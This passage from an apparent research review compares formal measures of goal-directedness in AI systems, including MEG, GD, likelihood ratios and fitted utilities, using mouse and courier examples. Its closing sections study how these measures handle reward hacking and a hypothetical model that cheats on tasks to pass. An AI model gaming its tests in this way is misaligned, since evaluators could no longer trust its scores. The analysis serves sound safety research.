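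Xu and Rivera define their likelihood ratio for policies that always take the same action in the same situation. The mouse has four such policies: go toward the cheese, go away from it, always go left and always go right. If every move in every situation gets its own random reward, each is optimal equally often, and all four score 1, which is no evidence of a goal. If the rewards may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, going toward it and going away from it are each optimal half the time. Those two policies then score 2, and the two that always go in one direction score 0. Here, too, the score depends on which variables the observer allows in a goal.

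### The checklist

The next table lists the eight older intuitions in order. "Likelihood ratio" is Xu and Rivera's measure, and "belief accuracy" is the score Arghal and colleagues give an agent's moves on its decoded map. "Fitted utilities" are those Mazeika and colleagues estimated from paired choices, and "drift" is the score Arike and colleagues used for their stock-trading agents.

| Intuition | Measures that keep it | Measures that change it | Measures that omit it |
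|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predictability from a goal | None in full | MEG, likelihood ratio and fitted utilities have to beat chance, not a mechanical explanation; belief accuracy counts matches with a shortest path | GD and drift score results; incoherence scores scatter |
| 2. A simple goal | None in full | MEG limits what a goal can mention; the likelihood ratio can use sparse rewards; fitted utilities use a fixed list of outcomes | GD, drift, belief accuracy and incoherence, because the experimenter picks the goal |
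| 3. Generalization | Drift, when the instructions change during a run | GD includes random disturbances in two tasks; the likelihood ratio asks whether one fixed policy suits many rewards; fitted utilities have to predict new pairs | MEG covers only situations that the policy reaches; belief accuracy and incoherence score one task at a time |
| 4. Far-sightedness | None in full | The likelihood ratio uses sparse rewards as a substitute; drift measures how long a goal lasts, not how far ahead the agent plans | MEG, GD, fitted utilities, belief accuracy and incoherence |
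| 5. Pursuit separate from competence | GD, for the skills that its subtasks test | Belief accuracy allows for false beliefs; drift subtracts a baseline; MEG and the likelihood ratio tolerate mistakes | Fitted utilities and incoherence have no correction for ability |
| 6. Coherence | Fitted utilities | MEG and the likelihood ratio explain a whole policy by one function; incoherence compares repeated runs; drift compares conditions or steps | GD and belief accuracy average over behavior that may be inconsistent |
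| 7. Rarity of the outcome | None in full | MEG depends on how few policies do as well; GD only subtracts the random average | The likelihood ratio, fitted utilities, drift, belief accuracy and incoherence |
| 8. A goal of the system's own | Fitted utilities, since nobody assigns a goal | MEG and the likelihood ratio accept any goal, whatever its origin | GD, drift, belief accuracy and incoherence need a goal or target from the experimenter |

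The measures best preserve the distinction between pursuing a goal and being competent to achieve it. Earlier writers could only describe this distinction, but GD lets researchers estimate it from subtasks. The measures also keep coherence, but divide it into several properties. A model may rank outcomes consistently, give the same answer on every run, or keep to one goal for a hundred steps, and none of these guarantees the others.

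In statistics, "variance" usually refers to how much a model's outputs change when it is retrained with different data or a different random start. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and vary only its prompts and sampling. If training gave each new copy of a model a different goal by chance, and each copy pursued its goal reliably, the errors would be mostly variance in the usual sense but mostly bias by their measure.

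The measures preserve one part of Dennett's criterion least, the comparison with a mechanical explanation. For the mouse that always turns left, MEG for the goal "be on the left" is the full 0.69 nats, although "it turns left" explains the behavior at least as well without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues would have compared the two explanations. MacDermott and colleagues call that work the closest to their own and explain why they prefer maximum entropy and a free choice of variables, but not why they drop the mechanical explanation. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that drawing policies uniformly only roughly approximates a list of possible devices, and that the original definition seems more elegant.

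### Omissions that the researchers state

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* explicitly excludes goals other than the one in the prompt, though it notes that measuring them would also be valuable. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias exists only relative to a target, so they chose tasks that have one. These restrictions are sensible for a first experiment, but they exclude most of what made goal-directedness a safety problem, namely that a system might pursue something nobody asked for. Such a goal can lower a model's GD or raise its bias, but it can't be identified from either score. The fitted utilities do come from the model's own choices, but the evidence that models act on those choices is weak.

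Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different consequences. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG may not capture this. They say the measure's "primary drawback" is that it doesn't necessarily generalize to new conditions, and they suggest measuring MEG again after changing the environment.

Suppose the cheese is always on the right, and one mouse goes right because it wants cheese and another out of habit. Both have an MEG of 0.69 nats. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left, the first mouse turns left and still scores 0.69. The habitual mouse keeps going right, but it also still scores 0.69, because MEG scores consistently avoiding the cheese as highly as consistently seeking it. Measuring MEG separately before and after the move therefore wouldn't reveal the habit, but fitting a single β to both situations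 would. The mouse that wants cheese would still score 0.69, while the habitual mouse would drop to 0, like the mouse in the table that always turns left.

Other papers mention this intuition without testing it. Everitt and colleagues describe goal-directed behavior in people as sensitive to the value of its outcome, and their list of psychological tests includes devaluation, in which an experimenter makes a reward worthless and sees whether the subject still works for it. None of their experiments with blocks tests this. One could tell a model halfway through a task that height no longer matters and that the user now wants the blocks sorted by color. A model that kept measuring heights would be acting out of habit. The nearest existing test is the stock-trading simulation with temporary goals, in which several models kept stocks they no longer had a reason to hold.

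Simplicity is different because the researchers replaced it deliberately. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's actions from the goal. In a footnote about utility functions that "overfit" a policy's behavior, they suggest penalizing complicated functions as an alternative. Xu and Rivera use sparse rewards and mention a prior favoring simple reward functions as another option. Excluding actions and using sparse rewards are easier than computing Kosoy's program length.

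GD, drift and belief accuracy don't need a penalty, because the experimenter states the goal in a sentence before the model acts. But the problem returns when someone has to explain a low score. A model that stops measuring blocks early may prefer short answers, and one that buys the wrong stocks may be trying to please investors. An observer can invent a goal to explain any shortfall, and GD has no rule for when such an explanation is too complicated to count.

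### Omissions without an argument

Most of the measures leave out far-sightedness, with hardly any discussion. Everitt and colleagues begin their paper with the danger of systems that use unsafe means to pursue a longer-term goal. But their formula has no term for how far ahead a model plans, and a run usually counts only if the model finishes within about a hundred steps. A model could have a GD of 1 on every task without ever considering anything beyond the current tower.

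Under MEG's theorem on instrumental goals, a system with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed toward tomorrow, but the reverse doesn't follow. A courier who cares only about tomorrow can reach the same maximum score as one who plans for the whole year, if the observer scores each courier by that courier's own goal over the same number of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss whether a longer horizon should make a system more goal-directed.

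Only Xu and Rivera gave reasons to expect their measure to favor far-sighted policies, even if those reasons are weak. Dropping far-sightedness may be right for a general account of goals that includes thermostats and hungry rats, which don't plan far ahead. But it removes a distinction that matters for AI safety, between a model that finishes a task carefully and one that works toward something months away.

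The reason MacDermott and colleagues give for MEG's lower scores on easy tasks is close to Yudkowsky's idea of rarity, but it concerns how many policies do well, while his concerns how many outcomes are at least as good as the one reached. Suppose a courier wants to reach the market, and one of eight roads leads there while the other seven lead to the station. If she always reaches the market, she has achieved the better of two outcomes, which is 1 bit of optimization power when counting each outcome equally. Her MEG is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, because only one of the eight roads leads to the market. The two measures agree if optimization power instead weights each outcome by how often a courier choosing roads at random would reach it.

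GD keeps only the subtraction of a random baseline. A model can score 1 by reliably picking the right one of two options or the right one of a million, because the formula is meant to compare models with their own abilities. GD alone therefore doesn't show how much a model can change the world, and the GD paper contains no argument that this older concern was mistaken.

### What the papers cite

The papers on MEG, the likelihood ratio, GD and belief accuracy all cite Dennett, but they use his work in very different ways. MEG is an attempt to formalize his view. Xu and Rivera take from him the idea that a system is goal-directed if observers can describe it well as having a goal. Everitt and colleagues cite him in one line, for the claim that goal-directedness is an important part of agency, and draw much more on psychologists who study persistence and attention. Arghal and colleagues cite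 him for the explanatory value of attributing goals, then score the model against an optimal path.

Fewer of the papers cite the coherence theorems. Xu and Rivera cite von Neumann and Morgenstern and Yudkowsky's essay on coherent decisions, and they note that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if it applies to whole histories. Arghal and colleagues also cite von Neumann and Morgenstern, but their scores don't use the axioms. The MEG paper cites neither the theorem nor Shah's essay, though its footnote on overfitting deals with the problem Shah describes.

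Neither MacDermott and colleagues nor Xu and Rivera cite work on optimization power, and Everitt and colleagues don't mention it in their review of related work. The researchers may have thought of the same idea independently, since it is a natural one for anyone who compares behavior with chance. But these papers also don't discuss the objections to optimization power, some of which apply to their measures. For example, Filan's bottle cap counts as a powerful optimizer when compared with its absence, and any score that compares a system only with chance could have a similar problem.

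Everitt and colleagues cite more of the earlier measures than anyone else, but they group them together, writing that the AI safety literature has often interpreted goal-directedness as a propensity to achieve a goal. Their examples include Kenton and colleagues, Orseau and colleagues, and Xu and Rivera. This is a poor description of Kenton and colleagues' paper, which Everitt co-wrote, because its definition counts a system that adapts to changed consequences as an agent even if it performs badly.

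### No common test

No study seems to have run two of these measures from different papers on the same models. Everitt and colleagues compare GD with task performance and with two tests of persistence, but they designed all of these themselves. Arghal and colleagues report several scores for one model and discuss MEG and GD without calculating either.

GPT-4o is the closest these studies come to testing the same model. Fitted utilities predicted 92% of its choices on new pairs of outcomes. Under a simple prompt, it abandoned its profit goal almost completely. In Blocksworld, it built towers nearly perfectly when it was given a plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan. The same model can therefore look very coherent on one measure, easily swayed on another and only partly committed on a third. These results came from different prompts, tasks and possibly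 versions of GPT-4o, so they don't show how the measures are related in general.

Researchers could compare the measures directly without much extra work. MacDermott and colleagues note that an average over recorded runs can replace the policy in their formula, as long as researchers can also try other policies in the environment. Arghal and colleagues' mazes meet that condition, and their study has ten runs for each grid, so researchers could estimate MEG, path accuracy and incoherence from largely the same data. Adding GD would require separate tests of reading the grid and planning a route. If the measures ranked several models in the same order, they might be detecting a common property; otherwise, researchers would have to stop using "goal-directedness" for all of them.

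### Combining goals

The older checklist may also be incomplete. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that goals have two main properties: they control rational behavior, and they combine with other goals and with knowledge. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and avoid injury will train more gradually than one who only wants to finish. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. Abel and Ho call this ability to combine goals with new knowledge "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior".

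Combining two goals is different from combining the behaviors that suit them. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat may want a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese without collecting either small one. A rat that wants all three has to find a new path that collects them.

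Abel and Ho don't discuss MEG, GD or language models, but their example reveals a gap in the measures, which mostly score one goal at a time. Suppose a courier has four routes. One passes the bakery, one passes the florist, one passes both and one passes neither. Two couriers behave as follows:

- Ana takes the bakery route half the time and the florist route the other half.
- Ben takes the route past both half the time and the route past neither the other half.

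Ana and Ben each pass the bakery half the time and the florist half the time, as a random courier would, so their MEG for either shop alone is 0. For the goal of passing both on one trip, Ben's MEG is 0.14 nats and Ana's is 0.29. Ana's is higher because she never passes both, and MEG counts systematic failure. This difference could not be predicted from their scores on the separate goals.

The Combined Task in Blocksworld requires a model to combine skills to reach one goal, so it doesn't test what interests Abel and Ho, which is what happens when the goals themselves combine. The business tasks that Arike and Donoway designed come closer, because a model has to make a profit without breaking the law or violating company values. A fuller test would give a model each goal separately and then both together. A model that handled each goal well but failed on the combination might know two routines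 without being able to work out what both goals require. Researchers would also have to check that the combined task wasn't simply harder.

Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics to describe what can go wrong. A goal's *syntax* is its form, such as a list of rewards, and its *semantics* is its meaning, which they take to be an ordering of policies from better to worse. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" have different forms but nearly the same meaning. Some forms also can't express certain meanings. For example, they report a theorem that rewards based only on the current state can't express every division of policies into good and bad ones.

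Suppose an experimenter wants a mouse to keep to one side, left or right, wherever the cheese is. The good policies are "always left" and "always right", and the bad ones are "toward the cheese" and "away from the cheese". If each move has a reward for each of the cheese's two positions, the two good policies together use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two bad ones, which means both pairs have the same total. No choice of rewards can therefore make both good policies score higher than both bad ones. MEG's algorithm for Markov decision processes and Xu and Rivera's sampling have this limitation, unless the observer adds the mouse's earlier moves to the description of the current state.

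This distinction also explains why sparse rewards are a poor sign of far-sightedness. Someone training a system for a distant goal can add rewards for progress along the way. If the system loses as much for sliding back as it gains for moving forward, the best policy stays the same. (Without that penalty, a runner could collect rewards forever by getting slower and then improving again.) The rewards are now dense, but the goal's meaning hasn't changed. Xu and Rivera's original definition depends only on the policy, so this change doesn't affect it. Their language-model classifier, however, was meant to detect whether the training rewards were sparse, which is a matter of form.

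### When a model tries too hard

GD measures how far a model falls below what its capabilities allow. Everitt and colleagues are also concerned about excessive goal-directedness. They write that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, because the end doesn't justify all means, and that it is good to make money but not by fraud. Their formula can't easily measure such excess.

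Whether an evaluator counts cheating as success can greatly change a model's score. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that could complete only short tasks honestly, but completed much longer ones by cheating, would have a far longer time horizon if METR counted cheating as success. A time horizon isn't a measure of goal-directedness, but measuring GD also requires someone to decide whether a result counts as a success.

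Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the remaining 30. Tests of its separate skills predict that it could solve 50, and random actions would solve none.

| How the evaluator treats cheating | Successes | GD |
|---|---|---|
| As success | 70 of 100 | 1.4 |
| As failure | 40 of 100 | 0.8 |
| Leaves those attempts out | 40 of 70 | 1.14 |

By the usual reading of goal-directedness (GD), a score of 1.4 would suggest that someone should test the model's skills again, and a score of 0.8 would suggest that the model wasn't trying hard enough. A model that solved 40 tasks and gave up on the other 60 would also score 0.8. Neither reading describes a model whose goal was to pass by any means.

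Similarly, incoherence can fail to capture reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make reward hacking relatively more important to study, but their coding experiment scores a model by the unit tests its code passes. Code that passed every test through reward hacking would have no measured error, so it would add nothing to bias or variance.

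MEG could detect overreach if an observer compared two utility functions. Suppose a model can make an honest attempt that passes half the time, cheat and always pass, or give up. One utility function rewards passing by any means, and the other rewards only an honest pass. If the model always cheats, its MEG is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, for passing by any means. Its MEG for honest passing is 0.41 nats, which is above zero only because the model avoids that outcome. If the model always makes an honest attempt, its MEG is 0 for passing by any means, because it passes no more often than it would by choosing among the three options at random, and 1.10 nats for honest passing. The observer would still have to decide which actions count as cheating and include them among the variables before calculating MEG.
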